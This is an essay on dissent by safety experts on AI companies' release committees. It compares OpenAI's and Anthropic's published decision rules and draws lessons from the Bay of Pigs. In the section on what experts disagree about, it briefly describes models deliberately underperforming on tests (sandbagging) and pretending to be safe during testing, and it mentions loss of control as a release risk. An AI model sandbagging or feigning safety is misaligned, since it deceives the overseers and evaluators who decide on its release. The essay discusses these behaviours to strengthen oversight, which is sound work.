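# Dissent by safety experts on AI release committees, and the decision rules that shape it

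## What a release committee decides and what it means to dissent there

A release committee is a group inside an AI company that reviews the evidence on a new model's safety and either advises on whether to release it or makes the decision itself. These committees deal mainly with severe risks from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The risks are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or that its developer could lose control of it. The committees' names vary; OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board. Some companies leave the task to one or two senior people.

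An adviser on the committee gives a judgment but does not make the final decision. The chair runs the committee, sums up its view and usually takes it to the decider, the person or body that decides whether to release the model. Dissent is a stated disagreement with the recommendation or decision the committee is about to give, so an adviser who keeps her doubts to herself has not dissented. Stated concerns can change the outcome. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns that its own researchers had raised, as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

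### One release decision, from the tests to the board

Companies divide the process in different ways. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has three stages: anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, and decide. A disagreement is easier to follow through a company if the process is divided into six: evaluations, a written report, the committee's review, its recommendation, the final decision, and oversight by the board.

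Evaluations test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Most developers set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, found such thresholds in nine policies and conditions for halting a deployment in nine. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two common types of test in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the testers infer that its biological risk is no greater. A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific ability that experts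 in the field believe would remove an obstacle to severe harm.

The scores depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply after some retraining, and a model may perform far better once it has software tools. METR warns that tests without a dedicated effort of this sort can significantly underestimate what a model can do. Some tests also use checkpoints, versions of the model saved before training ended, so the model tested may differ slightly from the one released.

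Staff then write up the results. The report compares the model's capabilities with the thresholds, describes the safeguards and estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards working. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to borrow from the safety case, a structured argument used in other industries to show, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They try to estimate residual risk by assessing each control, the controls in combination and the security of the surrounding infrastructure. Committee members who did not run the tests will know them mostly through this report. If a tester distrusted a result and the report doesn't mention it, the committee may never find out.

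At the review, the committee first compares the measured risk with the company's risk tiers and then checks whether the safeguards are adequate for that level of risk, following the order in a METR framework document (2025). The committee doesn't have to accept the report as given. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that a company board whose duties include overseeing model releases could check existing reviews, commission an outside audit or bring in a red team, testers who attack the model as a hostile user would.

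A committee may recommend releasing a model, releasing it with more safeguards or to fewer users, testing it further, or holding it back. An adviser can therefore object to the terms of a release without opposing the release itself. A recommendation to release also combines several claims. Microsoft's policy, one of those in METR's comparison, requires a case that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. An adviser may accept two of these claims and reject the third, and a one-line summary will not show that disagreement.

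A group of executives, a chief scientist or a board committee may make the decision; METR's comparison has an example of each. An override is a decision to go ahead, or to hold back, against the advice. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, but they define the risk tiers themselves.

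"Release" can also mean internal deployment, which may begin months before the public launch. A committee that first meets just before the launch has no say over those months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies assess the risks before they begin training or internal deployment, and that regulators be able to block either, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

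The board of directors, or one of its committees, oversees the decider. OpenAI's board committee receives briefings from company leadership on the safety evaluations for major releases and can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Directors are poorly placed to discover disagreements themselves because many work part-time and, as Schuett and colleagues point out, rely on management for information. A board that hears only from management won't learn of a dissent unless management mentions it.

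### What experts disagree about

Suppose a company wants to release a model that scores a little lower on biology benchmarks than the one it already sells. According to the report on the new model, it adds no biological risk. A biosecurity adviser on the committee objects.

A dissenting safety expert may think that the report misreads the evidence. Perhaps the benchmarks measure factual knowledge, while she is worried about practical help in a laboratory. Perhaps the testers gave up too early, or the model did worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues still described systems that only pretend to be safe during testing as a future problem, but the European code now commits its signatories to guard against sandbagging. A dispute like this has a right answer, at least in principle, and further testing can bring the two sides closer to it.

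A dissenting expert may instead accept every number in the report but still think the risk is too high, and no test can settle that disagreement. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that developers can make the risks very small but never precisely zero. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Schuett and colleagues count among the hardest parts of risk assessment. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's launches, resigned in 2026 over a disagreement largely of this kind. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he rejected the practice of releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI replied that it does hold models back when it needs to slow down.

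The biosecurity adviser knows more about pathogens than the chief executive does, but that gives her no special right to decide how much danger the public should bear. This is a reason to let experts advise and someone else decide, but not a reason to trust the company's executives with the decision. They have a commercial interest in the launch and, as Schuett and colleagues note of AI companies in general, are often remote from the people the risks affect most.

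Her objection may also concern procedure, for example that the tests ran on an earlier version of the model or that the committee received the report an hour before it met. An auditor can usually settle such a complaint from documents and dates, without any knowledge of biology. The version of Anthropic's policy in METR's comparison provided for an outside review of this kind, which would examine "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review can't establish whether a model is dangerous, because a company could release a dangerous model after following every step or a harmless one after skipping a step.

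In a meeting, advisers tend to word these objections the same way, such as "this isn't ready". A chair who mistakes a dispute about acceptable risk for a dispute about evidence will order another test, and the adviser will object again when the result comes in.

### Five rights to dissent

To say that safety experts "may dissent" can mean as little as that they may talk and as much as that they may stop a release. It can refer to any of five rights:

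- The right to speak unasked, that is, to state a disagreement without waiting for the chair to invite it. Example: during a discussion of the cyber tests, the biosecurity adviser breaks in to say that the biology tests were too easy.
- The right to have one's view reach the decider. Example: the chair recommends release and must attach the adviser's one-page objection, in her own words.
- The right to have one's view recorded. Example: the minutes state that the adviser wanted the release to wait for a laboratory study, and why.
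- The right to appeal, which means asking a person or body with authority over the decision to look at it again. Example: after the chief executive approves the release, the adviser takes her objection to the board's safety committee, which must answer her.
- The right to block. Example: the company's rules require the adviser's signature, she withholds it, and the model stays where it is.

An adviser can have one of these rights without the others. She may speak freely in a meeting, but the chair may then summarize it for the decider in a single sentence. The minutes may record her objection in full, but the decider may never read them. An appeal does little good if the launch happens before anyone hears it.

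Even a formal right to block a release is less secure inside a company than it appears. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding, and senior management or the directors can disband such a board at any time. Its veto therefore lasts only as long as the company's leaders are willing to respect it. Advisers can also resign publicly or threaten to, whatever the decision rule, and this may put pressure on the company.

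### The two costs of error

Rules on dissent should, among other things, prevent unsafe releases that somebody in the company foresaw. The company can avoid such harm, unlike harm that nobody expected, because it already employs someone who knows of the danger. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 claim that people in their field "see risks before anyone else" (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for dangers that first show up in tests on an unreleased model. Some releases are also hard to undo. Once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the company cannot recall the model as it could withdraw one that runs on its own servers.

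The opposite error is delaying a safe release because of a mistaken objection. Anthropic's decisions of November 2026 give some idea of what a delay can cost a company, though they came from its chief executive and nobody has shown them to be mistaken. Amodei put off the first stage of training for the next model by at least six weeks. He called this "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He also wrote of "costly delays" from setbacks in launching models, as quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors did not obviously mind. A needless delay can also make people less safe, if Amodei is right that AI systems are likely to be among the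 best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

A simple calculation compares the risk of releasing a model with the loss from delaying it. Let p be the probability that the release causes a harm of size H, and let D be the loss from holding the model back. If holding it back would prevent the harm, doing so is the better choice whenever p × H is greater than D, or equivalently when p is greater than D/H. If the harm would be a thousand times as bad as the delay, any probability above one in a thousand justifies holding the model back. An adviser who disputes the evidence is usually disputing p. One who finds the risk unacceptable is disputing how H compares with D, or denies that a calculation of this kind is a fair way to treat the people at risk. One who objects to the procedure is questioning how the estimate of p was produced.

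The rights that advisers hold affect how often a committee releases a dangerous model and how often it blocks a safe one. Suppose each adviser on a committee of ten objects to a dangerous model 30 per cent of the time and to a safe one 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If a single objection blocks a release, the committee stops 97 per cent of the dangerous models and 40 per cent of the safe ones. If blocking takes six objections, it stops almost no safe models, but only about 5 per cent of the dangerous ones. Real advisers read the same report and talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent and the true figures would differ. Still, the example shows why the right to block has a bigger downside than the right to speak or to have an objection recorded, which stops no release by itself and mainly takes up other people's time.

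What happens when the committee cannot agree also matters a lot. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a majority requirement could bias a board towards inaction. Inaction prevents a release if the committee must approve it, but allows the release if the committee must act to stop it.

Committees have trouble correcting these errors through experience. A dangerous release may cause a visible incident, but a needless delay leaves little evidence because nobody can observe what an earlier release would have done. A launch without incident does not prove the objector wrong either, because a harm with a one-in-a-hundred chance of occurring usually does not occur.

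### The choices in setting up a committee

Whoever sets up a release committee has to make the following choices, and whoever judges one can ask how the company made them:

1. Which of the five rights do the company's published rules grant, and to whom?
2. Must advisers volunteer an opinion, or may they wait until someone asks?
3. How does the chair put the question, and does silence count as agreement?
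4. Who speaks first, and when does the chair reveal a view?
5. Do advisers give their judgments in writing, in discussion or both, and in what order?
6. Does the committee vote, does anyone hold a veto, and who may override the result?
7. What does the record say about a dissent, and can the dissenter carry it past the chair?
8. What protects an adviser's job and standing after she has dissented?

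## What the companies' published rules let safety experts do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish enough about their release decisions for an outsider to check which of the five rights their safety experts hold. A company's published rules may grant a right, rule it out, or not mention it. If the rules don't mention a right, an adviser may well have it in practice, because of an unpublished procedure or a chair who likes to hear from everyone, but she could lose it without any change to the published rules.

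### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's release committee is called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The rules for it take up one page, Appendix B of the company's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025). The SAG consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The chief executive or their designee ("OpenAI Leadership") appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair's post to rotate.

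Whether a member gets another term therefore depends on the person whose release she may be opposing. The appendix doesn't protect her during her one-year term either, because it has no rule on removing members early.

The SAG's influence starts well before a launch. It approves the threat models that underlie OpenAI's capability thresholds. Each threat model describes how an AI model could lead to severe harm. In ambiguous cases, the SAG also decides whether the framework applies to a model. If the framework applies, staff run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report with the results and any observations that affect how to interpret them. The SAG can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or red-teaming by human experts.

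For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It should describe how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route, how well they work, what risk remains and any notable limitations of the information. The SAG can recommend deployment, request further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or different terms of release. OpenAI wants the SAG to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

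Under the framework, a biosecurity adviser on the SAG who thinks the biology tests were too easy can question the threat model long before the launch, argue for a deep dive once the results are in, or urge the group to seek an independent expert opinion. Oddly, an outside expert's opinion, once given, becomes part of the analysis that the SAG considers, while the adviser's own opinion has no guaranteed place in any document.

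The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". This could mean that the chair decides only when the members fail to agree, or that the chair decides whenever the group has to take a position and the members merely advise. Either way, the chair can recommend a release that every other member opposes. The chair can also decide whether a borderline model falls under the framework. If the chair concludes that it doesn't, the members may never receive a report to disagree with. In the appendix, the chair is also the only member with an individual line to leadership, for coordinating when a severe risk develops quickly.

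OpenAI's rules are the most explicit about whether safety experts can block a release. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and whether to accept the residual risk, and it can make them without the SAG's participation. According to the appendix, the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", which means to prevent a decision by prolonging debate. So neither the SAG nor any single member can stop a release by refusing to approve it or by delaying the decision.

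A rule against stalling makes sense, because a committee that could withhold its advice forever could stop a release without making a case. A deadline would have solved that problem, but OpenAI went further and allowed leadership to proceed with no advice at all. The appendix also does not require leadership to answer a recommendation that it rejects, although elsewhere in the framework OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments.

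The framework does limit leadership's freedom on paper. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each main area of risk. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and one at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. If nobody has assessed the safeguards, for example, a dissenter can report a violation, as OpenAI allows any employee to do. The commitment helps her much less if she only thinks the safeguards are too weak, because the SAG assesses whether they are sufficient, the chair settles the SAG's view, and leadership may accept any remaining risk.

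The board can overrule leadership by reversing a decision or ordering a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The framework gives members of the SAG no way to invoke the board's power to reverse a decision. A director who hears of a disagreement can ask about it, but advisers have no published route for telling a director about one. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues addressed their public letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, on the grounds that all three oversee safety at the company.

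OpenAI also promises to document the reports made to the SAG and the SAG's "decision and reasoning". Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. These records cover what the group concluded, so a member's dissent would appear in them only if the writer treated it as part of the group's reasoning.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's rules and the dispute over its Preparedness team

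These rules may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The 2025 version contains no standard for Critical safeguards and requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company has specified one. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

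OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor by the end of November 2026. On 9 November, the newest entries on its *Safety* news page were about a system for stopping AI workloads, a cybersecurity model and the prevention of violence. Appendix B is therefore probably still in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European code of practice, also refers to Appendix B for details of how the company governs deployment.

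The second policy adds some oversight but no rights for advisers. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and the SAG's recommendations inform this justification "as available and appropriate". This wording allows a justification without any recommendation from the SAG, consistent with the rule that leadership may act alone. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for European purposes. The SAG and several senior officers may propose changes to the policy, but the company's lawyers run the update process.

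A recent OpenAI post leaves unclear whether the SAG still sees every major release. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it advances to each new stage, from research to internal use and then to the public. The resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the SSC's oversight. The 2025 framework, by contrast, makes the SAG responsible for reviewing the reports on each deployment the framework covers. "May" could be loose drafting in a post for the general public. If it is accurate, some determinations never reach the SAG, and its members have no chance to dissent from them.

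It is also unclear who now writes the reports that the SAG reads. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The published rules don't show which account is right. The *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions a Head of Preparedness, but it is undated, and a company can have a head of preparedness without a separate team. The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't assign the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report to any named team, so OpenAI could move this work elsewhere without breaking or amending its policy.

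Such a move could affect dissent even if the rules about the SAG stayed the same. A tester who reports to the manager responsible for a launch may be more reluctant to write down that a result looks suspicious, which would leave the SAG's members with less to question.

### Anthropic's approval procedure

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The version in force in August was number 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It contains no standing release committee with members and a chair. Anthropic instead makes its main decisions about catastrophic risk through the Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The procedure has four steps:

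1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. The company asks for "comprehensive internal feedback", especially on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It usually consults trusted outsiders too.
3. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) together with the internal feedback and any outside feedback available. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any deployment or development plans that follow from it.
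4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that shares in overseeing the company.

Anthropic's rules commit the company to passing internal criticism to the decision-makers alongside the official assessment, an assurance that OpenAI's rules don't give members of its SAG. A biosecurity expert at Anthropic who finds the tests too easy can say so in her feedback, and the decision-makers should receive it even if the people who drafted the report disagree with her. The directors and trustees should also receive it later.

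The policy doesn't specify whom the company must ask for feedback, so the file may contain nothing from an expert whom nobody consulted. It also doesn't require the company to pass on comments in full or under the expert's name, so whoever collects them could reduce a page of technical objections to one line in a digest. The chief executive and the RSO don't have to reply. The board and the Trust normally hear of an objection after the approval, and the policy sets no waiting period in which they could step in before a launch, so informing them doesn't give the dissenter an appeal.

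Another limitation is that Risk Reports appear every three to six months rather than with each new model. If Anthropic publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of that model, but the policy does not extend the four steps to these analyses. An expert who objects to a launch between two Risk Reports may therefore have no formal round of feedback to contribute to.

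Each Risk Report must discuss Anthropic's decisions since the previous report to use certain high-risk models inside the company, including how Anthropic made them and whether they still look reasonable given new information. This could show that an expert who objected at the time was right, though only after the model has been in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also has a section on a review process before internal deployment, so the company's practice includes at least one check beyond the four steps.

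#### When the board and the Trust must approve

The chief executive and the RSO cannot approve a Risk Report by themselves if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must both give explicit approval too. Marginal risk analysis is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk, given the risks that other companies' models create anyway.

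Suppose Anthropic's experts conclude that a new model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If the company wants to release it because its safeguards make such help very hard to obtain, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report. If the main reason is that a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model, the board and the Trust must both approve the report too.

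This rule gives a dissenting expert an unusual opportunity to move the decision beyond the company's management, by showing that the case for release depends on what competitors are doing. But the policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison with competitors plays a "major role". The chief executive and the RSO will probably judge this first, so they would be deciding whether to give up their own final say.

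OpenAI allows for a similar argument, but the same decision-maker considers it. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A member of the SAG could argue that OpenAI had not met these conditions, but the decision would not go to the board as a result.

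#### What the RSO can stop

The RSO may be the only safety official at either company with an individual right to block a release. The RSO's duties include approving decisions on developing or deploying models, and the policy gives the "ultimate determination" on Risk Reports to the chief executive and the RSO together. The natural reading is that both must agree, so either can stop a release. But Anthropic does not call this a veto, and the policy has no rules for resolving a disagreement between the two or for appointing and dismissing the RSO. If the chief executive can replace the RSO at will, the right to block offers little protection when the two disagree. The experts who draft and criticise the reports have no such power under the policy.

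#### From fixed requirements to judgment

Changes to the policy have also affected which objections are likely to succeed. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version tied levels of capability to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under that version, an expert could object that a model was about to reach the next level without the required safeguards. If she was right about the facts, Anthropic's own commitment required it to pause.

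Since version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic has treated most of these requirements as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them alone. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The company must now explain in its Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. An expert who believes they don't is disputing a judgment that the policy assigns to the chief executive and the RSO, and can rarely show that releasing the model would break a rule.

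Under one firm commitment, Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay lasts until the company has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automating AI research, which the company may already have crossed. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays an account that Anthropic's stock-market filing now states that it "has met" the threshold, but the article is an AI-written summary of other reports, and the filing itself would be better evidence. Even if the account is right, the commitment applies only if there is also clear evidence of a lead.

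Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit. It added a statement saying so in April (Anthropic, 2026), and in November Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, Scripps News reported. Nothing in the policy would have let the company's safety experts insist on that pause if Amodei had opposed it.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other developers are less specific about who decides. In the 2025 frameworks that METR compared, Microsoft leaves the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme or their delegates. Google DeepMind requires approval from an appropriate corporate governance body once a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. xAI assigns particular risks to designated "risk owners". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is newer than that comparison, ends with a decision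 stage.

To try to change the decision-maker's mind, a Microsoft reviewer would first need to know whether an executive had delegated the decision, and to whom. Google DeepMind's phrase doesn't specify which body is the appropriate one. These provisions concern who is responsible, and none covers what a reviewer may do if she disagrees. They are therefore not enough to conclude that any of the four companies grants or rules out any of the five rights. Companies often replace these documents, so anyone judging one of the four should start with its current text.

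### Votes, minority opinions and appeals

Neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's provide for a vote among safety experts, a separate minority opinion or an appeal by an individual expert against a release decision, but they don't forbid these things either. The chair of OpenAI's SAG could poll the members and attach a dissent to the recommendation without breaching Appendix B. But the poll would not bind the chair, and the next chair could drop the practice.

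Both companies let staff report violations of the policy, and OpenAI's staff can also raise concerns about how the company implements it. An expert can use these channels if the company skipped a required report, but they are poorly suited to a complaint that the company followed every step and still accepted too much risk. At Anthropic, an outside review of a Risk Report could help with such a complaint, because it would cover the quality of the reasoning as well as the procedure. Anthropic's Trust has been able to request these reviews since April 2026. Only the Trust can request one, so an expert would have to persuade the trustees informally.

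The companies also differ in who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, and leadership then makes the final decision through the standard process. The chief executive could therefore reduce the SAG's role against its advice, unless the board objected. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Trust. The company must also publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record what has changed.

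The table compares the position of a SAG member at OpenAI with that of an expert at Anthropic who comments on a Risk Report. "No rule" means the published text neither grants the right nor rules it out.

| Right | SAG member at OpenAI | Expert reviewer at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| To speak unasked | No rule for meetings. Any employee may report a violation or a concern about implementation. | No rule. The company must seek internal feedback but may choose whom to ask. Staff may report violations. |
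| To have her view reach the decider | No rule. The group's recommendation and rationale go to leadership, and the chair has the final say on the group's position. | Granted for feedback on a Risk Report, which goes to the chief executive and the RSO. No rule on full wording or names. |
| To have her view recorded | No rule. OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning. | Granted in part. Internal feedback goes with the report to the board and the Trust, but there is no rule on minutes or a signed dissent. |
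| To appeal | No rule. The SSC can review a decision and the board can reverse it, but a member has no stated way to ask them to. | No rule. The board and the Trust usually receive the feedback after the approval. |
| To block | Ruled out. Leadership can decide without the group. | No rule for reviewers. The RSO's approval appears to be necessary, and the board and the Trust can each refuse when the case depends on marginal risk. |

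## Whether advisers must volunteer an opinion or wait to be asked

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule on whether safety experts must volunteer their opinions. A release committee's rules can limit advisers to answering questions, allow them to volunteer opinions as well, or require each of them to state a view before the committee makes its recommendation.

Before the American government backed an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, several of President John F. Kennedy's advisers had doubts about the plan. Some of these doubts never reached him, and others reached him late or in a weakened form. The case is well documented because investigators questioned the participants within weeks and the State Department later published many of the papers.

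### What the Joint Chiefs had to answer

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had trained a brigade of Cuban exiles to land on the Cuban coast and hoped the landing would set off an uprising against Fidel Castro. About 1,400 men went ashore on 17 April 1961. They ran short of ammunition on the first day, and Castro's forces captured nearly all of them two days later.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer) advised the president on military matters, but the invasion was the CIA's plan and they had a limited part in it. On 28 January, eight days after taking office, Kennedy ordered the Defense Department to review the plan. That afternoon Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, learned that the Chiefs' staff had instructions to "appraise and evaluate" it, according to a State Department editorial note. Admiral Arleigh Burke,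 then head of the navy, recalled in 1975 that the White House told the Chiefs many times that this was not their plan. He said it wanted only their personal opinions on various aspects, according to Walter Poole's official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011).

The Chiefs interpreted this role narrowly. Lemnitzer told the investigators afterwards that it was not "within our purview to approve the plan". General David Shoup of the Marine Corps argued that the Chiefs were responsible only for what the president might want to know about the plan's adequacy or its chance of success. On this view, advisers only have to answer the question they are asked, even if it is the wrong one.

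They did volunteer one important piece of advice. On 27 January they warned McNamara that the CIA's plan did not assure Castro's overthrow and made no provision for following up a success or averting a failure. They recommended that several departments draw up an overall plan together. This recommendation reached McNamara but seems to have been lost during the change of administration, according to the Taylor report, which General Maxwell Taylor's Cuba Study Group gave Kennedy in June 1961. Allowing advisers to volunteer advice has little effect if nobody has to answer it.

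### How "a fair chance" concealed the odds

The first version of the plan called for a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to mountains where the brigade could take refuge. Brigadier General David Gray led the review for the Chiefs' staff. His superior, General Earle Wheeler, wanted an overall judgment of the plan's prospects. He suggested the word "fair", and Gray agreed. When Wheeler asked for something more, Gray put the chance of ultimate success at 30 percent. Wheeler then gave Lemnitzer a preliminary assessment that called the plan "basically sound" and did not include Gray's figure.

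The figures are also missing from the evaluation that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to McNamara on 3 February. Several of its seventeen conclusions are worrying. One is that supplies would be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. Another is that, without a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. But the summary calls the assessment of initial military success "favorable", and the last conclusion is that the plan "has a fair chance of ultimate success".

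Poole thinks that McNamara would have concentrated on the favourable assessment and very likely did not realise that "fair" meant odds of 30 to 70. This is an inference, but a plausible one, since many readers would take a fair chance to mean about even or better. The Chiefs had answered the question without saying anything false. A duty to state a view would not have helped if they could still have met it with the word "fair".

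Kennedy did later get an estimate by asking for one, though not necessarily a better one. At a White House meeting on 16 March, he asked Burke how likely the operation was to succeed, and Burke said about 50 per cent. By then the plan had changed to a version that the Chiefs considered worse than the one Gray had given a 30 per cent chance. Burke may have meant something different by success or been more optimistic than Gray. Anyone who knew both figures could have asked him to explain the difference, but Gray's had gone no further than Wheeler.

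Kennedy's question also depended on what he already knew. Three officers had visited the brigade's bases in February. The one who assessed air operations put the odds against achieving surprise at about 85 to 15 and warned that a single enemy aircraft could sink all or part of the invasion fleet. The Chiefs told McNamara on 10 March that the officers' evaluations were generally valid, yet repeated that the initial assault should succeed. Kennedy would have had more reason to ask what would happen without surprise if he had absorbed the officer's estimate than if he had heard only the Chiefs' conclusion.

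### The preference that the Chiefs did not press

Kennedy rejected the Trinidad plan on 11 March because it involved the United States too openly. Within days the CIA produced alternatives, including a landing at the Bay of Pigs, on the swampy Zapata peninsula. The Chiefs heard a twenty-minute briefing on three of them on 15 March and immediately approved the staff's evaluations. They called Zapata the most feasible of the three, but added that none was as feasible, or as likely to succeed, as Trinidad, which they referred to as "the basic para-military plan".

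McNamara misread the memorandum and believed that the Chiefs favoured the Zapata plan. They had stated their preference for the Trinidad plan in writing, but in a secondary comparison that did not mention it by name. According to the Taylor report, this preference apparently never reached the senior civilian officials. Taylor's group concluded that the Chiefs, by acquiescing in the Zapata plan, had given others the impression that they approved of it.

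Lemnitzer had a good opportunity to correct this impression on 4 April, when Kennedy met his advisers at the State Department. By his own later account, he had argued strongly to Thomas Mann, an assistant secretary of state, before the meeting that the Bay of Pigs was a poor site. Mann replied that the president had already decided, so Lemnitzer did not raise the matter with Kennedy. Many people blamed Lemnitzer for the failure, so his account may flatter him a little, but in it he admits that he withheld his objection from the president.

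Kennedy had not made a final decision. He had reserved the right to cancel the landing up to 24 hours beforehand, and at the end of that meeting he said he wanted to think about it further the next morning. Lemnitzer could not easily check what Mann had told him. The Cuba Study Group found that senior officials had directed the operation through ad hoc meetings with no arrangement for recording their decisions.

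Burke later gave two reasons for the Chiefs' reticence. Under President Eisenhower, a decision ended the discussion, whereas Kennedy ran his meetings like a college seminar and could change a decision until it was carried out. The Chiefs thought matters were settled when they were still open. They also believed the new administration wanted to reduce the military's influence on foreign policy. In January the White House had cancelled a speech by Burke because it supposedly dealt with non-military subjects. After that, he said, the Chiefs were reluctant to volunteer opinions outside their professional field.

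Both problems could easily occur on a release committee. A biosecurity adviser may keep quiet because a colleague tells her the launch date is fixed, or because she thinks her doubts about the cyber tests are none of her business. A committee can prevent the first misunderstanding by stating the date the decision becomes final and who can change it until then.

### Fulbright, Schlesinger and the poll of 4 April

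The clearest objection at the meeting came from Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, whom Kennedy had invited from outside the administration. According to Gray's notes, written up five weeks later, Secretary of State Dean Rusk also opposed the plan. McNamara, Mann and Adolf Berle, an adviser on Latin America, approved of the general concept. But according to a State Department summary of the published documents, every adviser except Fulbright supported the plan. The summary cites the document that contains Gray's notes, so the notes are the better evidence on Rusk.

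Writers on the Bay of Pigs often describe this meeting as a poll of the president's advisers. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, recalled in his memoir *A Thousand Days* (1965) that Kennedy went around the table asking people what they thought. Gray recorded several people's positions but no formal vote, and no position for Lemnitzer or any other member of the Joint Chiefs. If Kennedy did poll the group, he did not draw out the views of the Joint Chiefs, the advisers best qualified to judge a landing site.

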